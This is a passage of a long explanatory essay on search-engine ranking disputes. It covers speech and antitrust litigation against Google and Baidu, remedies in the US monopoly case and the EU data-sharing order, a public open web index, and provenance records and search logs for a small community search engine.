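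In *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014), eight New York writers and video producers sued the Chinese search company Baidu under civil rights laws. They said it kept their pro-democracy work out of its US results at the Chinese government's request. Judge Jesse Furman dismissed the case, holding that Baidu had made an editorial judgement about which political ideas to promote. He also noted that Baidu couldn't silence the plaintiffs, because people could find their work through other search engines.

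*e-ventures v. Google* got further than other ranking lawsuits. In 2014 Google removed 231 of the Florida company's websites from its results as "pure spam". e-ventures sued for unfair competition and interference with its business, arguing that Google had acted in bad faith and had misdescribed its own removal policies. In 2016 a judge let the case go ahead because e-ventures had alleged that Google made false statements, which free speech doesn't cover. A different judge ended the case in February 2017. He compared removing a site to an editor's decision about what to print, and held that the First Amendment protects the decision even if it is unfair or made for profit.

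### Is a ranking an opinion?

The speech argument goes like this:

1. To rank pages, a search company must judge which ones best answer a query, and reasonable people can disagree about that.
2. Nobody can prove such a judgement false, so it is an opinion, and courts can't punish opinions.
3. The company also chooses which pages to include and in what order, as a newspaper editor does. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court held that a state can't make a newspaper print a reply it doesn't want.
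4. Damages for a low ranking would therefore penalise the company's speech, and an order to restore the ranking would compel it.

People disputed the idea that a ranking is an opinion as soon as the Search King ruling came out. CITP's *No Injunction for SearchKing*, a Princeton blog post, observed that page rankings don't necessarily reflect any person's judgement. Somebody identifying as Search King's lawyer commented that Google had patented PageRank and presented it as objective, and asked how anyone could "invent" an opinion. The Oklahoma court had reasoned that the calculation is objective but the resulting score is "fundamentally subjective in nature". I think that holds up reasonably well, because engineers choose what the formula rewards. Similarly, a restaurant guide's star ratings would still be opinions if they were calculated with a formula.

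The newspaper comparison in the third step is weaker, because readers know that a newspaper has a point of view, while most searchers assume the first result is the best match. Furman's remark about other search engines also fits Baidu, which few Americans use, much better than it fits Google. But dominance alone doesn't defeat the argument. Pat Tornillo, the election candidate who had demanded that the newspaper print a reply, lost even though he argued that a few owners controlled the press.

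Even if every ranking is speech, some claims fall outside the argument.

**False statements about ranking.** A company's description of how it ranks sites can be false, even though a ranking can't be. If Google lied to publishers by saying that it ignores advertising spending, the First Amendment wouldn't protect the lie. A publisher would still have to show that the statement caused its loss. KinderStart's claim failed because its harm came from the demotion, not from what Google had said about PageRank, and because Google hadn't made those statements in advertising or promotion.

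**Contracts.** In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court held that newspapers could be liable for breaking a promise to keep a source's name secret. By the same logic, a publisher whose licensing deal guarantees it links could sue if Google left them out, but the comparison site has no such deal.

The Supreme Court held in *Associated Press v. United States* (1945) that the First Amendment does not exempt publishers from antitrust law. A search company that pays phone makers to shut out rival engines therefore has a weak free-speech defence. The defence is stronger against an order to rank a particular rival higher, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether a judge could issue such an order.

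### What *Moody v. NetChoice* changed

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court considered Texas and Florida laws that limited how large social media companies remove or demote posts. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion strengthens Google's position because it treats a company's selection and ordering of other people's posts by its own standards as expression, which a state can't override to get a better balance of views.

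The Court didn't rule on search, even though Florida's definition of a platform was broad enough to include search engines. It sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't considered everything the laws covered. It also didn't address feeds whose software responds only to users' behaviour and applies no standards of the company's own. A ranker that only predicts clicks might be in that category, but Google's spam policies look much more like editorial standards.

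The laws also required companies to explain their decisions to users, and the Court left open whether this requirement burdens speech too much. A state might therefore be able to require reasons for a demotion even though it can't dictate the ranking. Kagan added that governments can enforce competition law to protect people's access to information.

### Immunity under Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, gives search companies a second defence. Google raised it alongside the First Amendment in its 2006 motion against KinderStart.

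Under Section 230, a company isn't treated as the publisher of information that somebody else provides. In *Marshall's Locksmith v. Google* (2019), locksmiths complained that Google, Microsoft and Yahoo filled their results with fake competitors, and a federal appeals court held that the companies were immune. The mechanic would probably lose too, because another person wrote the accusation, and would do better to find and sue the anonymous author. It is much less clear that Section 230 covers an AI Overview that repeats the accusation, since Google's own model writes the text.

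Another part protects companies that restrict material they consider objectionable, but only if they act in good faith, so e-ventures' allegation of bad faith helped it get past Google's first motion.

### Antitrust suits by small newspapers

Publishers have recently turned to antitrust law, which avoids most of the speech problem but has its own demanding tests. The Helena World Chronicle, an Arkansas weekly, and Emmerich Newspapers of Mississippi sued Google on behalf of US news publishers. Bloomberg Law's *Google Beats News Publishers' 'Monopoly Broth' Antitrust Claims* (2026) reports that Judge Amit Mehta, who also decided the government's monopoly case, dismissed their suit on 20 March 2026.

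At this stage a judge must assume the plaintiffs' factual claims are true. The newspapers alleged that Google supplied 95% of publishers' search traffic, and that the next two engines supplied 0.17% and 0.15% of Emmerich's. They still lost, for reasons given in the *Memorandum Opinion* of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia.

The main reason was the antitrust injury rule, which requires plaintiffs to have suffered harm in the market where competition was harmed. Suppose a bakery chain illegally drives out its rivals. Customers who pay more for bread can sue, and so can the rival bakers, but a flour mill that lost orders generally can't. The judge compared the newspapers to the mill because they supplied content to the search market but lost readers and licensing fees as news publishers.

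The newspapers also said they were Google's customers because they supplied articles in exchange for search traffic. The judge found no agreement to make that trade, only publishers who put pages online in the hope of visitors. This is the most debatable part of the ruling, because a company that can take content for free has no reason to sign a contract for it, and a publisher with little bargaining power therefore lacks the document it needs in court. But a judge who inferred a deal would have to invent its terms.

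Other claims failed on their facts. The newspapers put Google's share of online news at 66% by counting every visit to Google and YouTube, including visits to watch old music videos. They also argued that Google illegally tied AI Overviews to search, but the judge held that AI Overviews are a feature of search, not the separate product that tying requires. The judge noted that Gemini may well be a separate product. The newspapers' challenge to Google's purchases of Android, YouTube and DeepMind came long after the four-year limit for damages.

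### Chegg and Penske Media

Chegg, an online education company, sued Google in February 2025. Its shares lost a third of their value around the same time (Morris, 2025, *Online education company Chegg sues Google*). Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone and Variety, sued that September.

Chegg and Penske Media both relied on reciprocal dealing, in which a powerful seller makes its customers supply something in return. They said Google sent search traffic only to publishers that also let it use their content for AI answers, which then took away that traffic. Chegg argued that in a competitive market it could have refused Google and relied on other search engines (MLex, *Chegg urges US judge to reject Google's move to dismiss antitrust case*, 2025). Google replied that neither company had shown an agreement, let alone coercion (Whitford, *Penske Media fails to show reciprocal dealing in US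 AI search case*, 2025).

Judge Mehta dismissed both suits on 30 September 2026. The publishers had pleaded only that they expected traffic, and Mehta wrote that "an expectation is not an agreement", as quoted in *Are AI Overviews killing websites?* (Rao, 2026). The tying claim failed for lack of separate products, and the attempted monopoly claim failed because the publishers had defined the market too vaguely, according to *グーグルのAI Overviews訴訟、米連邦地裁がCheggとPenske Mediaの請求を却下* (久遠, 2026). Mehta didn't consider the claims under state law.

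The judge expressed some sympathy for publishers but left the problem to lawmakers. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews*, points out that the ruling can be appealed and doesn't settle whether AI answers infringe copyright. Google has meanwhile begun paying roughly 100 publishers for contributions to its AI products, according to PYMNTS's *US Judge Dismisses Publisher Antitrust Cases Against Google Over AI Search* (2026). Those payments could help a later claimant show what its content is worth, but not that Google had agreed to pay for it.

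### Yelp, the rival

Yelp, which publishes reviews of local businesses, sued Google in California in August 2024. It alleges that Google used its power in general search to favour its own local results and so monopolise local search and local search advertising. Because Yelp competes with Google in local search, it can claim an injury in the market it says Google harmed, which the newspapers couldn't.

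On 1 July 2026 the judge barred Google from denying that it had monopolised general search, a point the government had already proved, according to Law360's *Yelp Gets To Lock In Part Of DOJ's Search Win Over Google*. Yelp still has to prove its case about local search. It could also lose this advantage if an appeals court overturns the government's win. The Justice Department and Google have asked for a hearing in that appeal as early as 9 December 2026 (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

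The comparison site's position is closest to Yelp's, since it too competes with Google's local results. But US law has no equivalent of the EU's ban on self-preferencing. The Federal Trade Commission investigated changes to how Google displayed its own services and closed that part of its inquiry in 2013, largely accepting that the changes improved the product. The site's owner would have to show that Google's changes shut out competition, and that users didn't simply prefer them.

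### What a claimant must prove

An antitrust claimant who wants damages has to show:

- a properly defined market, with sound figures for Google's power in it
- conduct that excluded competitors, beyond terms that were merely harsh
- an actual agreement, if the claim depends on one
- a loss suffered in the market where competition was harmed, and its amount
- a violation that caused the loss within the past four years

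The matched-site calculation helps establish the amount, but not the first three points. In Helena, the court observed that rivals such as Bing could collect the newspapers' content just as Google did, so Google's terms hadn't excluded anyone. A stronger complaint would have to explain who was excluded and how.

Some evidence exists only in Google's files: the candidate lists and scores for a query, any record of an employee's intervention, and the tests and emails that show how Google expected a change to affect rivals. Courts can make Google hand these over in discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. The government's case revealed Google's study on lowering search quality.

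A private claimant usually has to survive a motion to dismiss first, and judges know antitrust discovery is expensive. Claimants therefore need to plead specific facts before they can see the best evidence. They can draw on the government's trial record, dated screenshots and their own Search Console exports. Even in discovery, a court order may let a claimant's lawyers, but not the claimant, read Google's confidential files.

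### Small and large claimants

| | Small publisher | Large publisher or rival |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Usually needs a class action or a lawyer who is paid only on winning | Can pay for years of litigation and expert economists |
| Time | KinderStart lost after a year; the Helena suit, filed in December 2023, after 27 months | Penske lost after a year and Chegg after 19 months; Yelp's case is in its third year |
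| Possible outcome | Most likely dismissal; at best a share of a class settlement | Dismissal for Chegg and Penske so far; at best damages, a settlement or a licensing deal |

Antitrust law triples a successful claimant's damages and makes the defendant pay the claimant's legal fees, which is why a lawyer might take even a small publisher's case. *Publishers lose Google case, for now* (Dudley, 2026) reports that owners of dozens of newspapers joined the Helena suit. Sharing the cost did not fix the flaws in their legal theory. A comparison site that has lost 2,500 clicks a day would probably do better to keep its records and wait for the ruling on Yelp's claims than to sue alone, as long as it does not miss the four-year deadline for suing.

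## Choosing remedies that reduce dependence on one provider

Even if the comparison site won its lawsuit and the mechanic got the false page delisted, both would still depend on Google. Reducing that dependence requires changing the market, which usually takes government action. There are four main kinds of remedy.

| Remedy | How it should work | Main cost | Privacy risk | Sign of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
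| Changing defaults | People, or the makers of their phones and browsers, choose an engine afresh | Browser and phone makers may lose income | Low | People try a rival and are still using it months later |
| Sharing data or results | Rivals improve faster, or borrow Google's results while they build their own | Years of supervision; less reward for investing | High, because searches can identify people | Rivals answer rare queries better and then manage without Google |
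| Breaking up the company | A separate owner of Chrome, for example, has no reason to favour Google | Disruption to products that work together | A new owner gets people's browsing data | The separated business sends searches to several engines |
| Building a public index | Anyone can start an engine without crawling the web | Permanent funding | More copies of pages about private people | The public uses engines that run on it |

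Google's market share can be a misleading measure of whether remedies are working. Sharma (2026), in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*, argues that the American remedies can succeed even if Google remains dominant. That seems right for publishers. If Google drops the workshop's page, the owner is better off when a few million people use an engine with a separate index, even if 85% of searches still go to Google.

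### The 2024 monopoly ruling

The US Justice Department and a group of states sued Google in October 2020. After a ten-week trial, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads shown with results.

The case centered on contracts under which Google paid Apple, Mozilla, Android phone makers and wireless carriers to make its engine the default. Google paid $26.3 billion for this in 2021, and the contracts covered about half of all US searches. Apple, for example, agreed not to set a different default in Safari's private browsing mode or to use different defaults on Macs and iPhones.

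Mehta found that the contracts were self-reinforcing. They brought Google more searches and therefore more data, which improved its results and attracted more users and advertisers. Google then spent part of the income on the next round of contracts. With fewer searches, rivals fell behind on quality and couldn't match the payments. Google's payments also gave Apple less reason to build its own search engine.

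He didn't find that the contracts were the only reason for Google's dominance, and this limited what he was willing to order.

### What the judge ordered

Mehta decided on remedies in September 2025 after a three-week hearing. The more drastic a remedy, the stronger the link he required between Google's illegal conduct and its monopoly. On that basis he refused to make Google sell Chrome. He also refused to impose choice screens or to ban Google from paying for defaults. His final judgment, in December 2025, did four things:

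- Google may still pay to be the default, but each contract ends after a year. Google can't make payment for one device or search box depend on getting another.
- Google must give qualified rivals a one-time copy of certain index data, along with some data on what people search for and click.
- Google must supply rivals with search results and text advertisements under five-year licences.
- A five-member Technical Committee, which Google pays for, helps the government enforce all this.

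The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia describes the two sides' dispute over the wording in its December opinion. Google's draft banned it from withholding any of its apps to promote Search or Chrome, but only from withholding Search, Chrome or the Play app store to promote its AI products. Google could therefore have required phone makers to install Gemini in order to get Google Maps. Judge Mehta called this a "semantic head fake" and applied the same rules to both groups of products.

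To qualify for the data and results, a company must meet security standards, accept audits, pose no threat to national security and show a plan to compete in search or search advertising. AI companies are eligible. Google wanted companies to prove all this again every year, in case one lost interest in competing and kept the data. Mehta agreed, and said that Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI should have no trouble.

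#### Borrowed results

Syndication gives a rival good results immediately, but the rival then relies on Google's index. Mehta wanted syndication to be a temporary bridge. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026), a rival may use Google's results for at most 40% of its queries in the first year, and for a falling share after that.

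The cap matters when dependence is measured by index as well as by brand. Suppose a rival takes five percentage points of the search market, and Google's share falls from 90% to 85%. If the rival gets 40% of its answers from Google, Google's index still serves 87% of all searches. A publisher missing from that index gains access to only another 3% of searches.

Google often bars licensees from changing the order of its results. Under the judgment, it can impose only the least restrictive display terms it already gives another licensee. A rival may not resell the results or use them to train a language model. Mehta also refused to make Google sell results at marginal cost, because such low prices would undercut other suppliers and discourage new ones.

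He chose five years partly on testimony that this would be long enough for a rival to become independent. He also cited Brave, which took about two years to move entirely to its own index. But Brave is only one example, and it still has very few users.

#### Is it too much or too little?

AEI, an American free-market think tank, thinks the economic case for data sharing is weak. AEI's *Google Avoids Breakup but Faces New Data Sharing Requirements* argues that if rivals need Google's data to compete, the value of Google's service must come from more than its default placement. AEI also asks how anyone can stop rivals from free-riding on Google's work. Mehta reasoned that Google got some of the data through its illegal contracts, so it shouldn't keep the whole benefit. He didn't work out how much, and held that the law doesn't require it.

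The Knight-Georgetown Institute has the opposite worry, that Mehta cut the government's proposal down so far that it would no longer work. Google's index appears to be at least ten times the size of its nearest rival's. The one-time copy is a weakness because, although a new engine could use it to find millions of pages it had missed, it won't include a workshop's site that opens the following month.

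### Putting the judgment into practice

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 December 2025 | Mehta explains and enters the final judgment |
| 16 January 2026 | Google files its appeal and asks for a pause on some remedies |
| 21 January | Mehta appoints the first three committee members |
| 3 February | The contract rules take effect |
| 30 March | The three members start work in full |
| May | Mehta refuses to pause data sharing |
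| 23 June | Mehta says Google should get more information about the committee |
| October | Google objects to measures the government has proposed |

The contract rules were the easy part, because Google only had to stop doing certain things. The other remedies needed a new organisation. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026), filed on 4 May, the committee had set up a legal entity, hired a controller and bought a web domain, but still had to settle privacy safeguards, licence templates and an application process. The government expected rivals to get data and results in "late fall 2026 or early winter 2027 at the earliest".

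That timetable is roughly what Mehta had planned for. The judgment lasts six years, and he allowed one for setting up. The slow pace also helped the government in May, when Mehta refused Google's request to suspend data sharing until the appeal was over. Hoodline's *D.C. Judge Keeps Heat on Google Over Search Data Sharing* (2026) reports that the slow rollout was central to his refusal, because rivals were so far from receiving any data that Google had little to fear in the meantime.

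Some of the delay looks avoidable. In early April the committee asked Google to recommend security standards and to name an employee it could interview, but a month later the committee had received neither. Google did, however, produce documents about its syndication deals within four days of a request.

The two sides also disagreed about secrecy. Rivals send the committee confidential business plans, and Google wanted access to some of this material. The dispute led to a court order in May. *US judge in Google search antitrust case wary of technical committee* (May, 2026) reports that Mehta said in June that Google deserved more information about the committee itself. Google can't object to a decision it knows nothing about, but a start-up may not apply if its largest competitor can read the application.

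Who runs the committee also matters to other companies in the industry. *Designing the Technical Committee for the United States v. Google* (Arnao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a plan for the committee, and the paper's contributors include an employee of DuckDuckGo, which stands to receive the data.

By October the two sides were arguing over details. According to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*, Google told Mehta that the government was demanding unreasonable measures beyond his order. Both sides have a broad right to bring such disputes to court, and Mehta had said in December that he doubted their promise to bring only the important ones.

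None of these procedures helps a publisher with a ranking problem. The committee takes complaints about whether Google is obeying the judgment, and the judgment doesn't say how Google must rank anyone.

### The appeals

Both sides have appealed. Google wants the appeals court to overturn the monopoly finding or, failing that, the orders to share data and results. In *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*, Google vice-president Mulholland (2026) gives the company's view that people use Google because they want to, and adds that Apple and Mozilla testified that they chose it for its quality.

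In court, Google argues that becoming the default search engine by making the best offer is ordinary competition. "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws," it wrote, as quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The government replies that the contracts harmed rivals by depriving them of the searches they needed to improve. It adds that Google disputes only the contracts with browser makers, so the finding should stand on the Android contracts even if Google wins that point.

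Google also says Mehta defined the market too narrowly, because search engines earn money from commercial queries and specialised sites such as Amazon or Expedia answer many of those. The government replies that people can't look up every subject on a shopping site, and that those who use specialised sites more also use Google more. The owner of the comparison site might have mixed feelings about a Google win, which would put the site in the same market as Google Search but also weaken the finding that Yelp and others rely on.

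In its own appeal, the government seeks a ban on paying for defaults. Mehta accepted that a ban might stimulate competition, since phone and browser makers would have to look elsewhere for income, and that continued payments could weaken his other remedies. But he refused the ban because it might hurt those companies and their customers, although he couldn't say with any certainty that it would. He left open a later ban if competition didn't recover.

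The government says the trial judge asked the questions in the wrong order. It argues that a judge must first ask what it takes to restore competition, and only then may weigh harm to others. In a filing reported in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, the states argue that without a ban on such payments, Google stays "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". Eight economists, lawyers and technologists support the government's appeal, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *US v. Google Amicus Brief*.

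The legal argument for banning Google's payments for default placement is strong, but the economic argument is less certain. If Apple kept Google as its default without being paid, Google would keep the searches and save the money. A ban works only if Apple would rather accept a rival's payment or build its own search engine than keep giving users the search engine they know.

The latest step is the joint request in October for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026. In its final brief, filed on 21 October, the government noted that the court had not yet scheduled one.

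### Selling Chrome

The government did not appeal against Mehta's refusal to order a sale of Chrome, so a breakup is no longer an option in this case. A second attempt to break up Google failed in September 2026, when a judge in Virginia instead ordered the company to open up its advertising technology. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that US agencies have tried three times to break up large technology companies and failed each time.

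That means there is no direct evidence of what a breakup would do to search. The case for a breakup is that it needs less policing, because a separate Chrome would choose its default search engine in its own interest and nobody would have to check every contract. But Chrome can't easily stand alone. Google told the court that it had not yet managed to separate the browser from ChromeOS, its laptop operating system. A buyer would also take over a browser with access to much of what people do online, and might be less careful with that information than Google.

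The larger problem with selling Chrome is that the sale would not include Google's search index. If the new owner kept Google as the default in return for payment, publishers would notice no difference. Selling the index would go further, but a single company would still own the dominant index.

### Choice screens

A choice screen asks people which search engine they want. It appeals to regulators because it costs little and takes no data from anyone. The results so far have been modest where Google had no well-known rival.

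The European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion in 2018 over its Android contracts. In 2020 Google began showing a choice screen on new Android devices in Europe, at first auctioning the places on it. Rivals paid Google each time someone picked them, so the places went to the companies that earned the most from each user. DuckDuckGo and Ecosia, which had priorities other than advertising income, did badly or stayed out. Google made the places free in September 2021.

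Google first agreed to offer Android users a choice of search engine in Russia, in 2017, after a complaint by Yandex, the country's own search company. The economists Francesco Decarolis, Muxin Li and Filippo Paternollo compared such interventions in *Competition and Defaults in Online Search* and found that Google lost less than one percentage point of market share in the European Economic Area but more than ten in Russia.

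Russians already knew Yandex, and many used it on their computers, whereas most Europeans had never tried the other search engines on the list. This fits the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, in which using Bing for a while led far more people to switch to it than being made to choose a search engine did.

In January 2026, the UK's CMA said it wanted to make choice screens a legal requirement on Android phones and add them to Chrome, and in September it put forward a proposal on them. Most British owners of new Android phones already see such a screen and pick Google, so a legal requirement will change little there. A choice screen in Chrome is more promising because it would reach people on devices they already own. But a rule limited to Android and Chrome would miss Safari on the iPhone, which accounts for a large share of UK searches.

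Two details of a choice screen would probably matter more than whether one appears: whether it lists AI assistants, which the UK's Android screen did not do in 2025, and whether it gives people a reason to try something unfamiliar, perhaps for a fixed period before choosing again. The CMA could test the screen's effect by showing it to a random half of users at first and comparing which engine each half uses two months later.

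### Europe's order to share search data

Article 6(11) of the Digital Markets Act requires Google to give rival search engines its ranking, query, click and view data on fair terms, after anonymising any personal data. The rule doesn't cover Google's index, so a rival can learn what people searched for and which results they clicked, but has to fetch the pages itself.

Google set up a compliance programme in March 2024 to sell search data, but hardly any company bought it. *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) explains why. For each query and result, the dataset gave little more than the country, device type, average rank, and number of views and clicks. Google released it every three months, one quarter late, so the average record was four and a half months old. Access lasted three years at most.

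On 16 July 2026 the Commission set out in detail what Google must do instead. The order finds no breach and imposes no fine, unlike the self-preferencing decision a week later. Google had to accept these changes:

| | Google's programme | Commission's order |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Google wanted to keep AI chatbots out | Rival search engines, including AI chatbots |
| Freshness | Quarterly files | Daily records |
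| Location | Country | Statistical districts, typically of 150,000 to 800,000 people |
| Price | Google wanted one that reflected the data's value | One that reflects the cost of sharing it |
| Length of access | Up to three years | Five years |

The rule for pricing the data could matter as much as the data. Data that would help a rival is very valuable to a company with 90% of the market, so a price based on that value could be high enough to deter every rival.

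#### Why the filter removed so much

Google protected privacy with two thresholds. It released a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. It then released the rank, views and clicks of a result only if at least five signed-in users had seen that result in the same country on the same type of device. The Commission found that this would remove more than 90% of unique queries.

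An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose 1,100 signed-in people each make one search:

| Query | People who typed it | With a threshold of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| "bicycle repair" | 1,000 | Kept |
| Six detailed questions, such as "cargo bike brake squeals when wet" | 28, 20, 15, 12, 10 and 6 | All removed |
| The mechanic's name and "stolen bicycles" | 5 | Removed |
| The mechanic's name and "cleared by police" | 3 | Removed |
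| A searcher's own name and an illness | 1 | Removed |

The filter removes nine of the ten distinct queries but only 100 of the 1,100 searches, or 9%. Google could therefore truthfully say that it shares most searches while giving a rival almost none of the distinct queries.

Some filter is necessary because anyone who receives the record in the last row learns that a named person is probably ill. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million search queries with numbers in place of users' names, and reporters soon identified one woman from her searches. The risk here would be greater if the records gave the exact day and the district.

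The query about a squealing brake, though, doesn't identify anyone, and it's the sort of query for which a rival most needs data. Any engine has plenty of its own data on "bicycle repair", but a small engine may never have seen a click for a question that 20 people ask in 13 months. Even a generous release of data may not transform the market, because Allcott and colleagues expected Google's data to improve Bing's click rate only a little.

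Lowering the threshold helps up to a point. With a threshold of ten users, the example keeps six queries instead of one and still removes all three that mention a person. With a threshold of five, it also keeps the query that pairs the mechanic's name with "stolen bicycles". Requiring a minimum number of users protects searchers, but it doesn't protect the people named in their queries.

The Commission rejected Google's method and relies more on contracts and audits that limit what recipients can do. This saves the useful queries, but it replaces a filter, which works whatever the recipient does, with promises that somebody has to enforce. A recipient that leaks the data can be penalised, but the leak can't be undone. Mehta has the same concern in the American case, where he expects user data to contain highly sensitive details even after safeguards. Google has appealed against the Commission's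 order.

If the order works, rivals should apply for the data and then return better results for rare queries. Before the first delivery, an outside tester could collect several thousand rare queries and have people rate each engine's results without seeing the brand, then repeat the test a year later.

### A public index

All the remedies so far leave Google's index as the one that others copy, borrow from or try to match. The information scientist Dirk Lewandowski has argued for years that the public should fund an open index instead. A government would pay for this expensive shared index but would not run a search engine itself. Many companies and groups could then compete to rank the same pages in different ways.

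The Open Web Index is Europe's main attempt to reduce dependence on one search provider. A consortium of 14 research institutions and computing centres began the work in September 2022 with €8.5 million from the EU and opened a pilot to outside users in June 2025. Several computing centres share the crawling and processing. Developers and researchers can download parts of the index, such as the pages in one language, and build their own services with them. The index is meant for people who make search engines, so searchers may use it without having heard of it.

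The index covers well over a billion web addresses. Google's held about 400 billion documents in 2020, according to testimony at the monopoly trial. Google's payments for UK defaults in 2024 were more than 400 times the EU's whole grant. On this budget, the project can't be expected to match Google across the web, but it could do well in a narrower field, such as scientific pages or the sites of one region, where a few hundred million good pages may be enough.

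Earlier public and volunteer search projects give reason for caution. France and Germany announced a joint search project called Quaero in 2005. Germany soon left, and the French part became a research programme on searching images and sound. Jimmy Wales, a founder of Wikipedia, opened Wikia Search in 2008 so that volunteers could shape the ranking, and closed it the following year with few users. Neither project gave ordinary searchers a strong reason to leave Google, so money was not the only problem in either case.

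A public index needs no record of who searched for what, so it avoids the problem with rare queries. It can still harm the people its pages describe. If it contains the anonymous page about the mechanic, every engine built on it may show the accusation. The mechanic would then need the operators to remove the page from the index and every downstream engine to fetch the new version. If a public body runs the index, the mechanic can ask it to remove the page, but a government could also pressure it to remove pages, so the rules for removal should be public from the start.

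### Copying a system and controlling it

Suppose a town's cycling clubs set up their own search engine by downloading the open index and a free ranking program. They inherit someone else's decisions about which pages to collect and what counts as relevant, and they have to pay for servers every month. If their only volunteer programmer moves away, they may not be able to change anything.

Neophytou and Mitra argue in *Open, to What End?* that copying a system doesn't by itself give communities power over it. Openness helps those who already have the skills, computers and time. A large company can do far more with an open index than the cycling clubs can, so a project meant to spread power may end up providing free material to firms that are already powerful.

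Supporters of open indexes could reply that a copy is still worth having, because the clubs can't change Google's index at all and a university or local library might run the servers for them. Both points are fair, and they are reasons to fund people as well as data. A grant that covers an engineer for five years could help the clubs more than another billion pages in the index.

Community engines can also give people affected by search results a say in the rules, a benefit that market remedies leave out. The people who run one can decide that a repair shop's page should not need many incoming links to rank well, or that a person named on a page can have it reviewed. DuckDuckGo or OpenAI could use Google's data for years without giving the shop or the person named any such say. An evaluator could judge whether a community controls its search engine by looking for a ranking rule that members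 changed and checking whether anyone without technical training took part in the change.

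## Building a search system whose results can be traced and contested

Suppose the cycling clubs get their grant, hire an engineer and open a search engine for their region, with an assistant that writes answers from the pages it retrieves. They would then make the decisions that Google made about the workshop and the mechanic. Rezk and colleagues found that searchers wanted to see the corpus, the ranking logic and a route to recourse together. The clubs can offer all three only if they start keeping records before they open.

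### A record for each document

Software that answers from retrieved documents doesn't keep such records by default, so the clubs have to build the record-keeping themselves. *ContextNest* (2026) points out that the standard design has no way to track who wrote a document, which version the system holds, or whether somebody changed it after it arrived.

*Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) is the usual starting point. It proposes a written description of every dataset, with questions about its purpose, contents, collection, processing, uses, distribution and maintenance. A datasheet describes a whole collection, though, and the mechanic needs to know about one page. The clubs therefore need a datasheet for the corpus and a short record for each document. The record for the anonymous page might look like this:

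| Field | What to enter | The anonymous page |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Web address, and the crawl or feed that supplied it | Address; October download of an open index |
| Owner | Whoever is responsible, or "unknown" | Unknown; the domain's owner uses a privacy service |
| Date taken | Date of capture, with a fingerprint of the text | 4 October 2026 |
| Permission | The terms, where staff found them and when | No licence; robots.txt allowed crawling on 4 October |
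| Changes made | Every step between capture and index | Menus removed; text split into three passages |
| Removal | Date, reason and who decided | None so far |

A fingerprint is a short code that software computes from the text and that changes if anyone alters a word. *OriginBlame* (2026), a tool for tracking AI training data, stores one for each record, along with its sources and a "revoked" flag. It links each original source directly to the final output and omits the steps in between. If the clubs' software turned the page into a summary and the summary into a list of local news, such a record would link the list only to the page, so staff couldn't tell whether the summary had introduced an error.

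A source's owner and the permission to reuse it need separate fields. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) combines aviation accident records from 128 source codes, and for 107 of them the licence field holds only the name of the publishing organisation. A check for empty fields would pass all 107, though none of those entries grants permission to reuse the records. Permission can also change. *RefinedGAW* (2026), a dataset of German academic web pages, can't filter old captures by opt-outs introduced later, so its download tool checks each site's current robots.txt. The clubs could run the same check at every refresh.

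Software should fill in most of this documentation when data is captured, because people tend not to. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that public datasets most often lacked the sections on collection and processing, which are the ones an investigator needs.

The removal field protects publishers from the clubs' own mistakes. In *Building a research-software catalog with a coding agent* (2026), a crawler collected the manuals of two programs twice, and a rule against duplicates deleted every copy. Nobody noticed until a user asked how to install one of the programs. If each removal entry lists the page that the removed page duplicates, a nightly check that the listed page is still in the index will catch the error.

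### A log that lets staff replay a result

The clubs also need a log of each search. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a record of an AI answer must capture the prompt, the retrieved text, the template that combines them and the model's configuration. For the clubs' engine, the log should hold:

- the query and the date
- the version of the index, and any filters that applied
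- every candidate from the first stage, in order, with its score
- the reranker that answered, its scores and the rule for breaking ties
- the final list and, for a written answer, the passages, the instructions and the full text of the answer

If the reranker reads 100 candidates, the log should list 200, so that staff can see the workshop's page at position 101. At 24 bytes per candidate, logging 10,000 searches a day takes less than nine gigabytes over six months.

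The final ranking depends on the order of the candidates as well as their scores. *Decision Models as Rerankers* (Gruber, 2026) compared 31 reranking setups on identical candidates. On two test sets, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna gave only four or five different scores to a query's 100 candidates, so the first-stage order determined most positions. Another model's NDCG fell by 0.130 on one set when Gruber shuffled the candidates.

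The log must also name the model that processed each request. Since 1 August 2026, the search hosting company Pinecone has passed requests for Cohere's Rerank 3.5 to its successor, which scores documents differently, according to Pinecone's *cohere-rerank-3.5*. A log that copied the model name from the request would be wrong from that date. Models can also be withdrawn entirely. In April, three Cohere models that convert text into numbers stopped working, according to the company's *Retirement of Embed v2.0 and Aya Expanse / Vision 8B* (2026). An index built with one of them can't take new queries until its owner converts every document again with another model.

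For these reasons, staff can't replay a search by running it again. *NovaFabric* (2026) treats a prompt sent to a hosted model a month later as a new experiment, and *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes software that stores each model response and reads it back instead of calling the model again. The clubs need stored responses to see why the workshop ranked where it did in March, and new runs with one change, such as a wider window, to see what would have helped.

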